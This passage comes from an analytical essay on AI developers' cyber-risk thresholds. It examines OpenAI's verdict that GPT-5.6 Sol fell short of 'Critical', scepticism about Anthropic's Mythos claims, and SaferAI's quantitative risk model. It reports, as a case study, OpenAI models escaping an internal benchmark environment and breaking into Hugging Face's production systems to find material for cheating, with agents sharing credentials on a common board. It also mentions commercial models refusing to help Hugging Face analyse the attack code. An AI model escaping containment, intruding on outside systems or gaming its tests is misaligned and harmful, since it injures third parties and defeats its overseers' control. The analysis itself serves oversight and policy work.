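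Precise limits can also fail. In August 2025 xAI promised not to deploy any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, an honesty benchmark. A week later, as Gallagher recounts, it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, explaining that the limit wasn't meant for coding models. A later model scored 49%. The precise limit didn't prevent xAI from breaking its promise, but it allowed anyone to see the conflict without access to the company.

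Developers have good reason to rely on judgment when they weigh evidence about a new model with imperfect tests, but much less reason to be vague about what a verdict obliges them to do. OpenAI could have said in one sentence in April 2025 whether High cyber ability is enough to require misalignment safeguards or whether the model must also have long-range autonomy, because the answer doesn't depend on how fast models improve.

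When the text does not settle the question, the company currently decides how to interpret it. Gallagher points out that no independent body can resolve a dispute over that interpretation before a model ships, and suggests following financial accounting, where an expert board writes the standards under a regulator's supervision. Without such a body, vague terms can hinder critics as much as they protect developers. Johnston thought that, on a plain reading, the July models had reached Critical, but conceded to Nolan that the words "of all severity levels" left OpenAI room to disagree.

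## Was OpenAI right that GPT-5.6 Sol fell short of Critical?

On 9 July 2026, OpenAI published the full card with its reasons for placing GPT-5.6 Sol below Critical. By 13 July, Sol and an unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Several critics thought the break-in showed that OpenAI's models had reached Critical. It was certainly evidence about the fifth step of a rule-out, the claim that a model which falls short in tests would also fall short against real targets. But it overturns the verdict on Sol only if the attack met OpenAI's definition of Critical and Sol could have carried it out alone.

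### The one test for Critical

Among its own cyber tests in the card, OpenAI assigned the CTFs and CVE-Bench to the High threshold and only VulnLMP to Critical. It labeled three other benchmarks "informational". OpenAI said it also considered its other evaluations, but Sol had saturated the CTFs, so the verdict rested mainly on VulnLMP.

In VulnLMP, the model looks for unknown flaws in widely used, hardened software, including browsers. It gets the source code and a harness that can keep many lines of investigation going for days. It chooses where to look, builds its own tools and tries to turn what it finds into an exploit. Many bugs only crash a program, so OpenAI treats a crash as a lead, not a success. A stronger result requires a separate checker to confirm that the model did real damage or gained some control over the program, such as reading memory that should be off limits.

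Sol's best runs gained partial control of hardened software, in one case through a memory flaw that GPT-5.5 had only managed to use for a crash. But Sol never completed a working exploit chain by itself. OpenAI attributed this to poor judgement rather than too little searching. Sol struggled to decide which leads deserved more work, to turn crashes into control, and to discard bugs that could only crash the program.

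This is a much better argument about the vulnerability condition than the ones OpenAI gave in 2025. A model that can't write one critical-severity exploit for any of its targets falls short of that condition, however many systems count as "many". The targets were real software, so OpenAI didn't have to guess how much harder real software would be. OpenAI also had a recognizable threshold, a complete exploit chain or another confirmed Critical-level result, though it didn't say whether it had set that threshold in advance.

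The card doesn't give the number of software projects OpenAI used, the number of campaigns it ran or the size of its "high" computing budget. If Sol could complete an exploit in one campaign out of twenty, it would still fail ten campaigns in a row about 60% of the time. OpenAI also wrote that the campaigns were "supervised and redirected over time", without explaining whether people or software did the redirecting. If people did, Sol failed even with their help, which would make the result more reassuring.

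### "In standard configurations"

OpenAI claimed that Sol produced no working critical-severity exploit in any of the tested projects "in standard configurations". The phrase most naturally means software set up the way people normally run it. On that reading, the claim would still be true if Sol had broken a version with unusual settings or with some protections switched off. OpenAI didn't say whether that happened.

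Breaking a weakened version wouldn't make a model Critical, but it would be a sign that the model was close. For example, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra took 29 hours to build a full attack on a browser, and experts then found that the browser it had attacked lacked some of the protections in the public version. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, and it succeeded after 12 more hours. If OpenAI had stopped at the first success, it could have truthfully written that Astra had no working browser exploit in a standard configuration.

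### The condition that VulnLMP did not test

A bigger problem is that VulnLMP tests only one of the two conditions for Critical. It does not test the condition on whole attacks, which could mean getting into a company's network, moving between its machines and finding the data, usually without any source code.

A model that is bad at breaking browsers can still be good at breaking into companies. Real attackers often get in with a stolen password or a known flaw, and then need only one or two new exploits, perhaps in software much easier to break than a browser. So failing VulnLMP doesn't show that a model would fail at such an attack, though OpenAI could argue that it does because the attack needs good exploits.

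The card had little direct evidence on whole attacks, and most of it came from AISI and Irregular. Irregular reported limitations against hardened targets, but the card describes no attempt by Sol on a network with active defenders. So in July, OpenAI had a decent argument on the vulnerability condition but not much of one on the attack condition.

### Mowshowitz's reading before the intrusion

Zvi Mowshowitz wrote *GPT-5.6*, an independent review of the preview version of the card, before anyone knew about the intrusion. He thought Sol had come "reasonably close" on VulnLMP but had never put all the steps together. He considered combining the steps the right thing to test, because GPT-5.5 could already do any single step that Anthropic's Mythos could, and the practical danger comes from a model that can carry out the whole sequence. He guessed that Sol was about a third of the way to Mythos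 in hacking ability.

Mowshowitz broadly accepted the verdict on Sol but was less sure where OpenAI's threshold for Critical was. He thought Mythos would count as Critical, but that the correct answer from the outside was "maybe". When he asked two language models for the chance that Mythos would qualify, he got estimates of 20% and 22%. He thought these were too low, but added that if they correctly reflected how OpenAI classifies models, it would suggest the company was "trying rather hard to avoid Critical classifications".

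The language models' guesses are weak evidence about OpenAI. But the definition looks flawed, because a careful reader couldn't tell whether the strongest hacking model of the time met it. Sol was easier to judge because it hadn't produced a complete exploit in the test. The published definition would have been little help in judging a model that sometimes succeeded.

### What the models did to Hugging Face

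OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that its models had carried out the attack during an internal test. The test used ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model has to turn known software flaws into working exploits. OpenAI had reduced the models' refusals and left off its usual safeguards to measure their full ability. The models got out of the test environment and targeted Hugging Face in search of material that would help them cheat.

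OpenAI described the extent of the attack in a technical report on 26 August. Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents (copies of the models working with tools) ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production worker machines. They took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. In under 13 hours, they went from a foothold on one worker to administrator-level access across several groups of machines. OpenAI connected the attack to its own models only on 20 July, so it couldn't have considered the attack when it published the card.

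OpenAI did have an earlier warning. In late June, agents taking the same benchmark found an unknown flaw in commercial software that OpenAI hosted internally, and used the flaw to gain administrator control of the software. OpenAI's responders found the compromise on 5 July and reported the flaw to the vendor on 6 July, three days before the card came out. OpenAI's account of this episode names the unreleased model and not Sol, so it doesn't contradict the verdict on Sol. But the agents had produced a working zero-day exploit in a real product, which is what VulnLMP was meant to find.

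The models also had more resources than users normally have. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that some had reasoning budgets "far beyond" those of OpenAI's public products. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, counted about 700 agents in the attack. The ExploitGym runs in OpenAI's July card lasted two and six hours, while the attack lasted days, with hundreds of agents sharing what they found. If the third step of a rule-out requires testing a model at full strength, the accidental attack came closer to that than the published ExploitGym runs did.

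ExploitGym would also have scored the whole intrusion as a failure. It counts a success only if a judge confirms that the model used the intended flaw, and Hugging Face's servers weren't part of the exercise. That rule is sensible for a benchmark, but it means a model could take over a real company's systems during the test without raising its score.

### The claims that Critical had been met

On 25 July, Nolan reported the views of three critics. Nathan Calvin of Encode said it "looks awfully like this internally deployed model met the critical criteria" and asked whether OpenAI disputed that. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project thought a plain reading of the framework put the models at Critical, because they had worked alone over a weekend, tried different ways in and chained several zero-days. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, said that if this attack didn't reach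 Critical, OpenAI had to say much more about how the threshold works.

Calvin was discussing the internal model, so his argument and OpenAI's verdict on Sol could both be right. Wildeford mainly asked for an explanation. OpenAI didn't answer Nolan's specific questions about the threshold but said it would publish a technical report after its review.

The day after the disclosure, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, published *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026). It argued instead that the attack should not have surprised anyone, at least in terms of the models' ability. Public tests had already shown frontier models finding flaws in real code, chaining exploits together and taking over simulated company networks. Both Mythos and Sol were also far above the earlier trend on Epoch's index of cyber ability, which tracks how well models develop exploits and hack into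 realistic systems.

Epoch wrote with hindsight and conceded that the details would have been hard to predict. Its index is also hard to reconcile with Irregular's finding that Sol was at most slightly better than GPT-5.5. But Epoch's main point is fair, because OpenAI's own card included AISI's and Irregular's results next to the below-Critical verdict.

This doesn't show that Sol was Critical, and Epoch didn't say it was. If those results made the attack foreseeable, either OpenAI understood that a model below Critical could help break into a real company, which would mean the threshold is very high, or it had the evidence and underestimated what it meant. The second seems to be true for the unreleased model, at least. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated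 what that model could do.

### Did the attack meet the definition?

It's harder to argue that the attack met the vulnerability condition. The models used at least three zero-days, by Epoch's count, and worked without human intervention. But the exploits have to be "of all severity levels". Johnston told Nolan that this might require something like kernel-level access, meaning control of the core of an operating system. The clearest kernel exploit in OpenAI's technical report came on 19 July, when agents took over one of OpenAI's own machines, but they adapted a published exploit for a known flaw rather than using a zero-day.

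On the other hand, security teams usually give very high severity ratings to flaws that let an outsider run commands on a company's servers. The models used such flaws, so it isn't obvious that the condition also requires a kernel exploit. OpenAI presumably meant that a Critical model can exploit flaws up to the most serious kind. If so, "all severity levels" is confusing.

The word "many" is a bigger obstacle for the critics. The zero-days that got the models into Hugging Face were in one vendor's software and in Hugging Face's own systems, and two is not ordinarily many. However, OpenAI's main evidence for rating Astra Critical was also attacks on two systems, a browser and an operating system. If Astra belongs above the Critical threshold and the July models below it, the difference has to be how well defended the targets were rather than their number.

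The attack condition doesn't mention severity or require many targets. The model needs only "a high level desired goal", and the agents had less direction than that, since nobody asked them to attack Hugging Face. Forlini notes that OpenAI hasn't published the prompt, so it may have contained useful hints about how to attack. But the agents inferred on their own that Hugging Face might have what they were looking for.

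The strategy also has to be "novel". OpenAI's framework gives as examples operations that involve new zero-days and operations that involve new methods of command and control, meaning ways of sending orders to machines an attacker has taken over. The attack clearly fits the first example. OpenAI wrote in July that the incident showed models can find "novel attack paths in real-world systems without source-code access". VulnLMP had supplied the source code, so the real attack was harder than the test in this respect.

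The remaining question is whether the targets were "hardened". Unlike AISI's ranges, Hugging Face had a working security team, which detected and stopped the attack, though only after the agents had gained administrator-level access. But the agents got in partly by using login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally made public. Hugging Face's business also requires it to accept files from strangers, which gives an attacker more openings than a bank would. OpenAI's own test environment was also a target, and the company would have difficulty arguing that it was not hardened, having called it "highly isolated".

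The two models together plausibly met the attack condition but didn't clearly meet the vulnerability condition. Johnston's reading of the framework was reasonable, but he couldn't prove it. To refute it, OpenAI would have had to define "hardened".

### Sol's share of the attack

OpenAI's much better defence of its verdict on Sol is that Sol did little of the difficult work. OpenAI says in the technical report that the other model, an internal research prototype, primarily drove the intrusion. Instances of the prototype carried out the main confirmed chain of attacks on Hugging Face, which included reading files from production machines, retrieving private data and setting up private command channels.

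Sol's recorded part was smaller:

- One Sol agent checked that some exposed Hugging Face credentials worked and used them to create a repository.
- Another repeated an exploit that other agents had already tried, ran code on a different production machine and got temporary credentials from it. When it tried to use them to reach further into the system, Hugging Face's controls blocked it.
- Two more used credentials from production systems to read private data. One of them had picked up its credential from a message board that the agents shared.

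This fits the VulnLMP result quite well. Sol could carry out serious steps, but in OpenAI's account the other model found a way through and kept going. If OpenAI had to classify only Sol, the intrusion gives little reason to move Sol from High to Critical.

But it doesn't prove that Sol couldn't have led the attack. An agent that can take a working exploit from a message board doesn't need to develop its own. To compare the models fairly, OpenAI would have to run Sol alone, with the same budget and no access to the prototype's discoveries. Readers also can't tell from a list of actions how often each model tried and failed.

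The prototype was also "comparable in scale" to Sol. OpenAI had trained it to be more persistent and to work better with other agents, among other things. Persistence and teamwork may therefore explain at least part of the difference between the two models, and an attacker can partly supply both with good software around the model. An ordinary attacker can't retrain Sol, because OpenAI doesn't release its weights, but could run many copies of it, have them share notes and restart them when they give up. The attack is weaker evidence about Sol than the headlines implied, but it suggests that the margin between Sol and a more dangerous model was thin.

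### What verdict did the prototype have?

OpenAI doesn't seem to have published a verdict on the prototype. In its September announcement, OpenAI called Astra "the first model we are designating at this level", so it had never designated the prototype as Critical. Either it had rated the prototype High or below, or it hadn't reached a verdict. It's quite possible that it hadn't reached one, because the test that went wrong was a routine test of the prototype's hacking ability.

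The framework can cover a model that OpenAI has no plans to release. OpenAI lists agents "deployed only internally" among the systems it covers, if they substantially advance the frontier of capability. The framework's extra safeguards during development also apply to models that OpenAI only forecasts will reach Critical. The Critical safeguards exist for models that are dangerous before anyone releases them, and the prototype turned out to be one. That purpose weighs against any argument that a research prototype used by a handful of staff wasn't "deployed".

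OpenAI stopped training the prototype on 25 July and had deactivated and encrypted it by 28 July. That day, it said it would take the incident to its Safety Advisory Group and the board's safety committee under the framework once it had finished its review. OpenAI therefore treated the prototype much as the framework requires for a Critical model, but only after the attack and without classifying it as Critical.

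Outsiders argued in detail about Sol but had no comparable debate about the more dangerous model. Developers normally publish system cards with releases, so a model that stays internal may never get one. This matters less for High, which mainly restricts release, than for Critical, where the public verdicts can leave out the models the threshold is most meant to cover.

### From Sol to Astra

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical for Astra. It repeated that it had assessed Sol as High and said Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face attack. It cited new evaluations and expert assessments of Astra, but didn't yet say what Astra had done that Sol had not. Nobody outside OpenAI could tell at the time whether Astra was much more capable than Sol or OpenAI had become more cautious after the attack.

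The September system card answers most of that question. Astra was much more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's experts had Astra work on a browser and an operating system, with the source code, web access and up to 64 subagents (copies that take on parts of the job). The experts supervised for safety and checked the results, but they couldn't offer ideas or steer the research. OpenAI also reported several tests of both models.

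| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox Bench: exploiting flaws, all but one of them zero-days, in software like that used inside OpenAI | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| SRE-Bench: working out how programs function without their source code, best of four attempts | 68.7% | 99.2% |
| Expert-led attack on a hardened browser | Not reported | Succeeded on the official release after 41 hours in total |
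| Expert-led attack on a hardened operating system | Not reported | Succeeded within 12 hours |

Sandbox Bench is the best support for the July verdict on the vulnerability condition. It mostly measures whether a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in real software, and unlike VulnLMP, it has a published number of targets. Sol succeeded on one target. The test is internal, and OpenAI had an interest in showing that Sol was well below Astra, but the gap between the two models is far too wide to be chance.

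Other parts of the case for Astra are less solid. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public benchmark that tests whether models can exploit known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine, but OpenAI suspected that Astra's training data had included some of the answers. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then exploited a different one from memory. OpenAI therefore built a new set of 20 flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did much better than Sol on these, and also found two zero-days.

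OpenAI's accounts of the operating system attack also differ slightly. In its 1 September announcement, OpenAI wrote that Astra had combined multiple flaws to gain full control, but in the system card it wrote that Astra finished the exploit with one flaw. Either would be serious, but readers need to know which account is correct to judge how difficult the attack was.

OpenAI retired VulnLMP, the test that had kept Sol below Critical, so the card has no Astra score on it. The card also has no Sol result for the expert-led attacks that helped put Astra above the Critical threshold. Given the Sandbox Bench result, Sol would probably have failed at those attacks even with 64 subagents and 41 hours. But OpenAI had both models, and running Sol under those conditions would have been the most direct check on the July verdict.

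### Changes to the rules

OpenAI changed its practices before it had a new framework. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), dated 18 August, it said it had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer and restarted it on 28 August. It also promised to "evolve" the framework to cover training as well as deployment.

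In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached Critical, but Astra reached Critical before the update. OpenAI didn't break a promise, because it had only said what it expected to do. However, it still hadn't defined "hardened" or "many" when its models entered the range where those terms mattered most.

Later evidence has mostly supported the verdict on Sol. Sol did poorly on Sandbox Bench and never completed Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range, which both Astra models completed. Zero Energy had no active defenders, but it was a much better test of the attack condition than anything in the July card. AISI published the result nearly five months after OpenAI gave its verdict. Sol was probably below Critical at the time of the verdict, but OpenAI was partly lucky to be right, because it had hardly tested the attack condition, though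 it had shown reasonably well that Sol fell short on the other condition.

The verdict was also less informative than it sounded. A model below Critical can still take part in a break-in at a real company, and a model of about the same size with different training can lead one. OpenAI seems to have drawn a similar conclusion. Its new monitoring system covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model uses tools, for any model at least as capable as Sol, including models the company has placed below Critical. OpenAI estimates that this adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it monitors.

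## Do security researchers think the danger is overstated?

Most critics of the verdict on Sol thought OpenAI had understated the danger, but others in the security industry complain that AI companies overstate it. Companies also have a reason to exaggerate, because they attract customers, investors and press when people believe their models are formidable. This complaint is mainly about Claude Mythos Preview. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that it would not release the model generally because of its hacking ability. Instead it gave about 50 organizations access through Project Glasswing, a programme to find and fix flaws before attackers got a similar model.

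Sceptics make three claims that are easy to confuse:

- The model is less able than the company says.
- It is able, but adds little to what attackers already have.
- It is able, but helps defenders more than attackers.

Only the first argument contradicts a verdict that a model has reached a threshold like OpenAI's. The second doesn't contradict a verdict under Google's threshold, which depends on uplift, because Google measures uplift against a world without generative AI. A cheap rival model with the same skills therefore doesn't reduce it. The third is mostly about who should get the model.

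### Is Mythos less able than Anthropic said?

Anthropic's *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reported that Mythos had found thousands of high- or critical-severity flaws. Developers had patched less than 1% of what it found, so Anthropic withheld the details and outsiders had to take most of the claim on trust.

Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super-hacker, it's a sales pitch* objected that the "thousands" relied on just 198 manual reviews. In 89% of those, Anthropic's contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating. A random sample of 198 reports would be large enough to give the true agreement rate to within about five percentage points. But these reports probably weren't random, because Anthropic filtered its findings first and sent the most severe ones to the reviewers.

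Bruce Schneier, a well-known security writer, and David Lie made a similar point in *Mythos and Cybersecurity*. They wrote that Anthropic had shown the public a "highlight reel" without saying how often Mythos flagged code that was fine. Anthropic has a partial answer, since most of the bugs it described were memory errors, which a standard tool can confirm by running the program. This check doesn't help with flaws in a program's logic.

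Davi Ottenheimer ran no tests for flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, but he read Anthropic's 244-page system card closely. His best point is that Anthropic's most quoted figure, 181, counts successful attempts, not different exploits. Mythos wrote working exploits for Firefox's JavaScript engine 181 times in 250 attempts, while the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded twice. Mythos used crashes that Opus 4.6 had found and Mozilla had already fixed, in a test version without the browser's sandbox. Nearly every success relied on the same two bugs, and when Anthropic removed them, the success rate fell from 72.4% to 4.4%.

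Ottenheimer went too far in concluding that the advance was "little more than a rounding error". Opus 4.6 had the same bugs to work with and almost never managed to exploit them. In a separate test on open-source software, Mythos took full control of ten fully patched programs and Opus 4.6 of none. Ottenheimer found better evidence of a limit later in the card, in a sentence saying that Mythos found no novel exploits in a properly configured sandbox with modern patches.

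In May, someone with access to Mythos used it to scan the data-transfer program curl for Daniel Stenberg, its lead developer. The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Stenberg's team accepted one as a low-severity vulnerability and judged three to be false alarms and one to be an ordinary bug. He called the hype around Mythos "primarily marketing", though he thought all modern AI models were far better at finding flaws than traditional tools.

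Other AI tools had already prompted two or three hundred fixes in curl, which may have left little to find. But Stanislav Fort, founder of the AI security company AISLE, says his company's system found six more vulnerabilities in the version fixed after the Mythos scan. Mythos had missed them, at least in one scan with unknown settings. By November, curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026 from all sources. Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that a newer Anthropic service sent the project 45 supposed vulnerabilities that month. The team confirmed five, all of low severity, and classed 36 as "just bugs". Anthropic doesn't seem to say which model the service uses, but the results fit Schneier's worry that real problems would be labelled as more serious than they are.

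Mythos also did badly on one common type of web flaw, which lets a user see someone else's data by changing an identifier. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* ranked it 15th of 17 set-ups for the share of known flaws found. Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, warns that it graded Mythos by a different method and that Mythos was looking for many other kinds of flaw at the same time.

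Mozilla's bug fixes in Firefox are the strongest evidence on Anthropic's side. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April and credited 271 to Mythos, according to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, an essay by a penetration tester (someone paid to test systems by trying to break into them). Mythos seems to have been a real advance that Anthropic described with some flattering numbers.

### Could cheaper models find the same bugs?

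The most widely cited sceptical evidence came from Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*. Fort gave eight small or cheap models the flawed code behind two bugs that Anthropic had showcased, one in the operating system FreeBSD and one in OpenBSD. All eight spotted the FreeBSD bug, including a model that cost $0.11 per million tokens. Only one fully worked out the subtler OpenBSD bug.

However, Fort had given each model the one function that contained the flaw, along with hints. For OpenBSD, he told the models to consider what happens when sequence numbers wrap around, which is central to the bug. A program that answered "vulnerable" to everything would also have scored eight out of eight on FreeBSD. After a reader raised this problem, Fort tried the patched code. Of the six models he ran three times, three called it vulnerable every time and only one was right every time.

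False alarms matter because almost all code is fine. If a model wrongly flags 1% of the files in a 35,000-file project, someone has to check 350 false alarms to find a handful of real bugs.

Two other companies gave the models less help. Semgrep gave five models the whole file without hints (*Needles and haystacks*, 2026). Vidoc Security had each model divide the file into sections, then sent a separate agent to examine each one (*We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models*). Fort built a simple scanner that works through every file in a project (*System Over Model*).

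| Test | What the models were given | FreeBSD bug | OpenBSD bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fort, first test | The flawed function, with hints | 8 of 8 models | 1 of 8 fully |
| Semgrep | The whole file | No full success; GPT-5.4 came close in 2 of 8 runs | No full success; one model came close in 1 of 8 runs |
| Vidoc Security | The file, in sections the model chose | GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6, 3 of 3 runs each | Opus 4.6 in 3 of 3 runs, GPT-5.4 in none |
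| Fort, scanner | The whole file, with background written by a model | All 6 models at least once in 3 runs | No result claimed |

Opus 4.6 missed the OpenBSD bug in all eight of Semgrep's whole-file runs but found it in all three of Vidoc's runs. The companies graded answers differently, but the most likely reason for the different results is that Vidoc's procedure made the model look at every part of the file. This supports Fort's main argument, that the system around a model matters as much as the model.

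But all the tests in the table started from a file or function that people already knew was flawed. Mythos's agents also started from one file each, but nobody knew beforehand which files had bugs. Fort came closest to these conditions when he ran the scanner on the whole FreeBSD kernel. It produced hundreds of candidates, and people working with coding assistants checked the best 30 to 40. Some were real, previously unfixed bugs, and all the work, including a scan of OpenBSD, cost under $100 in model fees. So cheap models can find new flaws in important software, if someone sorts through the results.

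None of these tests tried to build a working exploit. Mythos had broken into FreeBSD by splitting its attack across 15 network requests, because the flaw left room for only about 300 bytes at a time. Fort told his models about the size limit and asked for a solution. None suggested splitting the attack, though they proposed other approaches, which he didn't test. The reproductions therefore show that other models could also find bugs, but not whether they could exploit them.

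Fort and Vidoc both sell systems built around AI models, so they benefit if people believe the system matters most. Schneier cited AISLE's work in both of his April essays on Mythos, and *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* reports that he advises the company.

### Did GPT-5.5 make the restriction pointless?

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public soon after Anthropic announced Mythos, and the two models did about equally well on many hacking tests, including the UK institute's simulated company network. Sceptics argued that if anyone could buy a model as good as Mythos, then Mythos couldn't add much to what attackers already had.

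*Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* largely accepts that they are overstated for general hacking, but not for exploit writing. On ExploitBench, Mythos took full control using 16 to 18 of 41 known browser bugs, while GPT-5.5 managed one or two. The security firm XBOW also found Mythos much better at spotting flaws from source code alone. GPT-5.5 was cheaper to run, and XBOW thought it was probably the better choice for most purposes. One reader noted that some of the less impressive Mythos scores came from an early version of the model.

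GPT-5.5 therefore weakens the case for restricting Mythos but doesn't remove it, because Mythos was far ahead at turning flaws into working exploits. Limited computing capacity may also have been a reason for the restriction. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic was holding the model back until it had enough capacity to serve customers.

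### Was the July disclosure marketing?

When OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, the SANS Internet Storm Center, which monitors security threats, advised readers in *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* to treat the account "as marketing until it is independently corroborated". Its reasons were that the report was preliminary and came from OpenAI itself, that the company had deliberately reduced the models' refusals, and that the story conveniently showed off their abilities. It added that the techniques were ordinary, although an agent combining them without supervision was new.

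The advice was sensible, but there was already some corroboration. Five days earlier, Hugging Face, the victim, had described the intrusion and identified the attacker as an autonomous agent system, though it didn't yet know who was responsible. METR and Redwood Research later counted the agents involved. Outsiders have corroborated the break-in, its automation and its scale, but the account of which model did what, which matters most for the verdict on Sol, still comes from OpenAI. The reduced refusals are a good reason not to expect the same behavior from an ordinary chatbot, but they don't cast doubt on the models' ability.

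Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of AI hype, repeated an engineer's remark that OpenAI's report read like marketing. But he thought the attack showed that Mythos "is no fluke" and called for a slowdown or a pause.

### Are attackers exploiting more flaws?

If AI were helping attackers a lot, they would probably exploit more vulnerabilities. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *100.000 CVEs* that the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 vulnerabilities recorded in 2026 by 13 November. Another tracker, CVE.ICU, had counted 97,664 a day later, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. A VulnCheck researcher attributed most of the surge to AI, but the firm credited only 442 of the vulnerabilities to Anthropic. According to VulnCheck, the share that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4%.

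A steady share sounds reassuring, but it is a share of a much larger total. Applying 1.4% to CVE.ICU's counts gives:

- 2025: 48,150 × 0.014 ≈ 670 exploited flaws
- 2026, to mid-November: 97,664 × 0.014 ≈ 1,370 exploited flaws

The number of exploited flaws has therefore roughly doubled, with six weeks of the year left. If AI had only added trivial bugs that attackers ignore, the share of flaws exploited should have fallen.

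This doesn't prove that AI helped the attackers. They may have had more published flaws to choose from, and a count of flaws doesn't show how many organizations were hit through each one. In July, VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only about 1% of the flaws that AI discovered. One of its researchers said AI was so far helping research more than exploitation (Poireault, 2026, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*).

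Public exploit code is also less useful than its volume suggests. By mid-August, VulnCheck had reviewed over 17,800 exploits and write-ups, and was on course to review about 40% more in 2026 than in 2025. But Peterson (2026), in *Death By 20,000 PoCs*, writes that fake AI-generated exploits are now common, and that the firm's most common reason for rejecting a code repository is that it contains no exploit.

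The claim that AI adds little for attackers has become harder to defend since April. In September 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group concluded in *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* that AI was measurably changing the pace of exploitation as well as discovery.

### Do defenders gain more?

Anthropic expects defenders to gain more than attackers in the long run. Carlini and colleagues compare AI models to fuzzers, tools that feed a program random input until it breaks. People feared that fuzzers would help attackers, but fuzzers became a standard defence. Schneier, in *On Anthropic’s Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing*, called the launch a "PR play" but accepted that the models were getting better at attacks. He thought defenders had the advantage for now, because an AI can find and fix a flaw more easily than it can find and exploit one, but he expected that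 advantage to shrink.

The Firefox fixes support this view, but a flaw is harmless only once someone has fixed it and users have installed the fix. Of the 41 real problems in Anthropic's November report to curl, 11 were still unfixed when Stenberg wrote about them, even though curl is unusually well run.

Safeguards can also hinder defenders. When Hugging Face investigated the July attack, the commercial models it tried first refused to process the attackers' code. Hugging Face had to switch to GLM 5.2, an open model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, which it ran on its own machines. A developer that exaggerates a model's danger may therefore keep useful tools from the people under attack.

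### Do both kinds of critic want the same evidence?

Security researchers largely do think the danger is overstated. Schneier and Lie asked for independent audits and compulsory publication of overall performance figures. Stein-Perlman asked for similar things, though he thought the companies were too quick to rule out danger. All three would benefit from a full record of a test, including the failed attempts, the budget, the help the model got and the defences that were switched off.

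They would read the record differently, though. Someone who suspects that a verdict is too lenient wants to know the most a model can do. A sceptic wants to know what the model usually does, how many false alarms come with each real finding, and whether a cheaper model or a competent person could do the same. In the Firefox test, a critic who thought the verdict too lenient would point out that Mythos needed only two good bugs to succeed repeatedly, while a sceptic would point out that it rarely succeeded without them. Anthropic had published both figures, but 181 was the one that spread.

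## Can cyber risk be estimated in numbers instead of test scores?

Even a complete record of a hacking test shows only what a model can do. The harm it causes also depends on how many criminals use it, how often they attack and how well their victims are defended. Some researchers therefore want to estimate the harm in dollars a year and judge a model by that figure.

SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, has made the most detailed attempt to estimate cyber risk in numbers. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of attack and estimates how much AI adds to the damage from each.

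### SaferAI's method

The team first defined nine scenarios, each with an attacker, a target and a method of attack. The attackers range from an amateur with $1,000 to the best cyber unit of a leading state. The scenarios include invoice fraud, ransomware, sabotage of power companies and the theft of weapons designs.

The team then broke each attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques grouped under 14 goals, such as getting into a network or moving between its machines. In the model, an attack succeeds only if every step succeeds. The expected loss per year is:

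L = N × A × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ) × D

N is the number of attackers, A is the number of attempts each makes in a year, and D is the damage from one successful attack. Each p is the chance of completing one step, given that the attacker completed the step before it.

The team first used crime statistics and security firms' reports to estimate these values for a world in which attackers get no real help from AI. It then asked experts how each value would change if attackers had an AI that could solve a particular benchmark task and everything easier. The tasks came from Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges, and BountyBench, a set of real flaws that companies had paid outsiders to find.

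Nine human experts answered these questions for one scenario, in two rounds with a discussion in between. For each value, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible figures, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two figures. Asking people to do this for all nine scenarios would have taken too long, so the team also simulated experts by telling copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different specialists, such as a malware analyst.

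A computer then picks a random value from an expert's range for each factor, multiplies the values and repeats this many thousands of times. This method, called Monte Carlo simulation, produces a spread of possible losses instead of a single figure.

### One scenario: ransomware at a small company

In this scenario, groups of about ten criminals attack companies with 75 to 250 employees through a flaw in software exposed to the internet. They copy each company's files, encrypt the originals and demand a ransom.

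To estimate the number of attackers, the team started with about 700 affiliates, criminals who use ransomware supplied by its developers. It assumed that these included 200 groups of ten, that 40% of the groups attacked companies of this size, that 40% of those both stole and encrypted data, and that 29% of those got in through software flaws. That left about ten groups. Each group makes about 200 attempts a year with a 6.4% chance of success, and a success costs the victim about $0.8 million:

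10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

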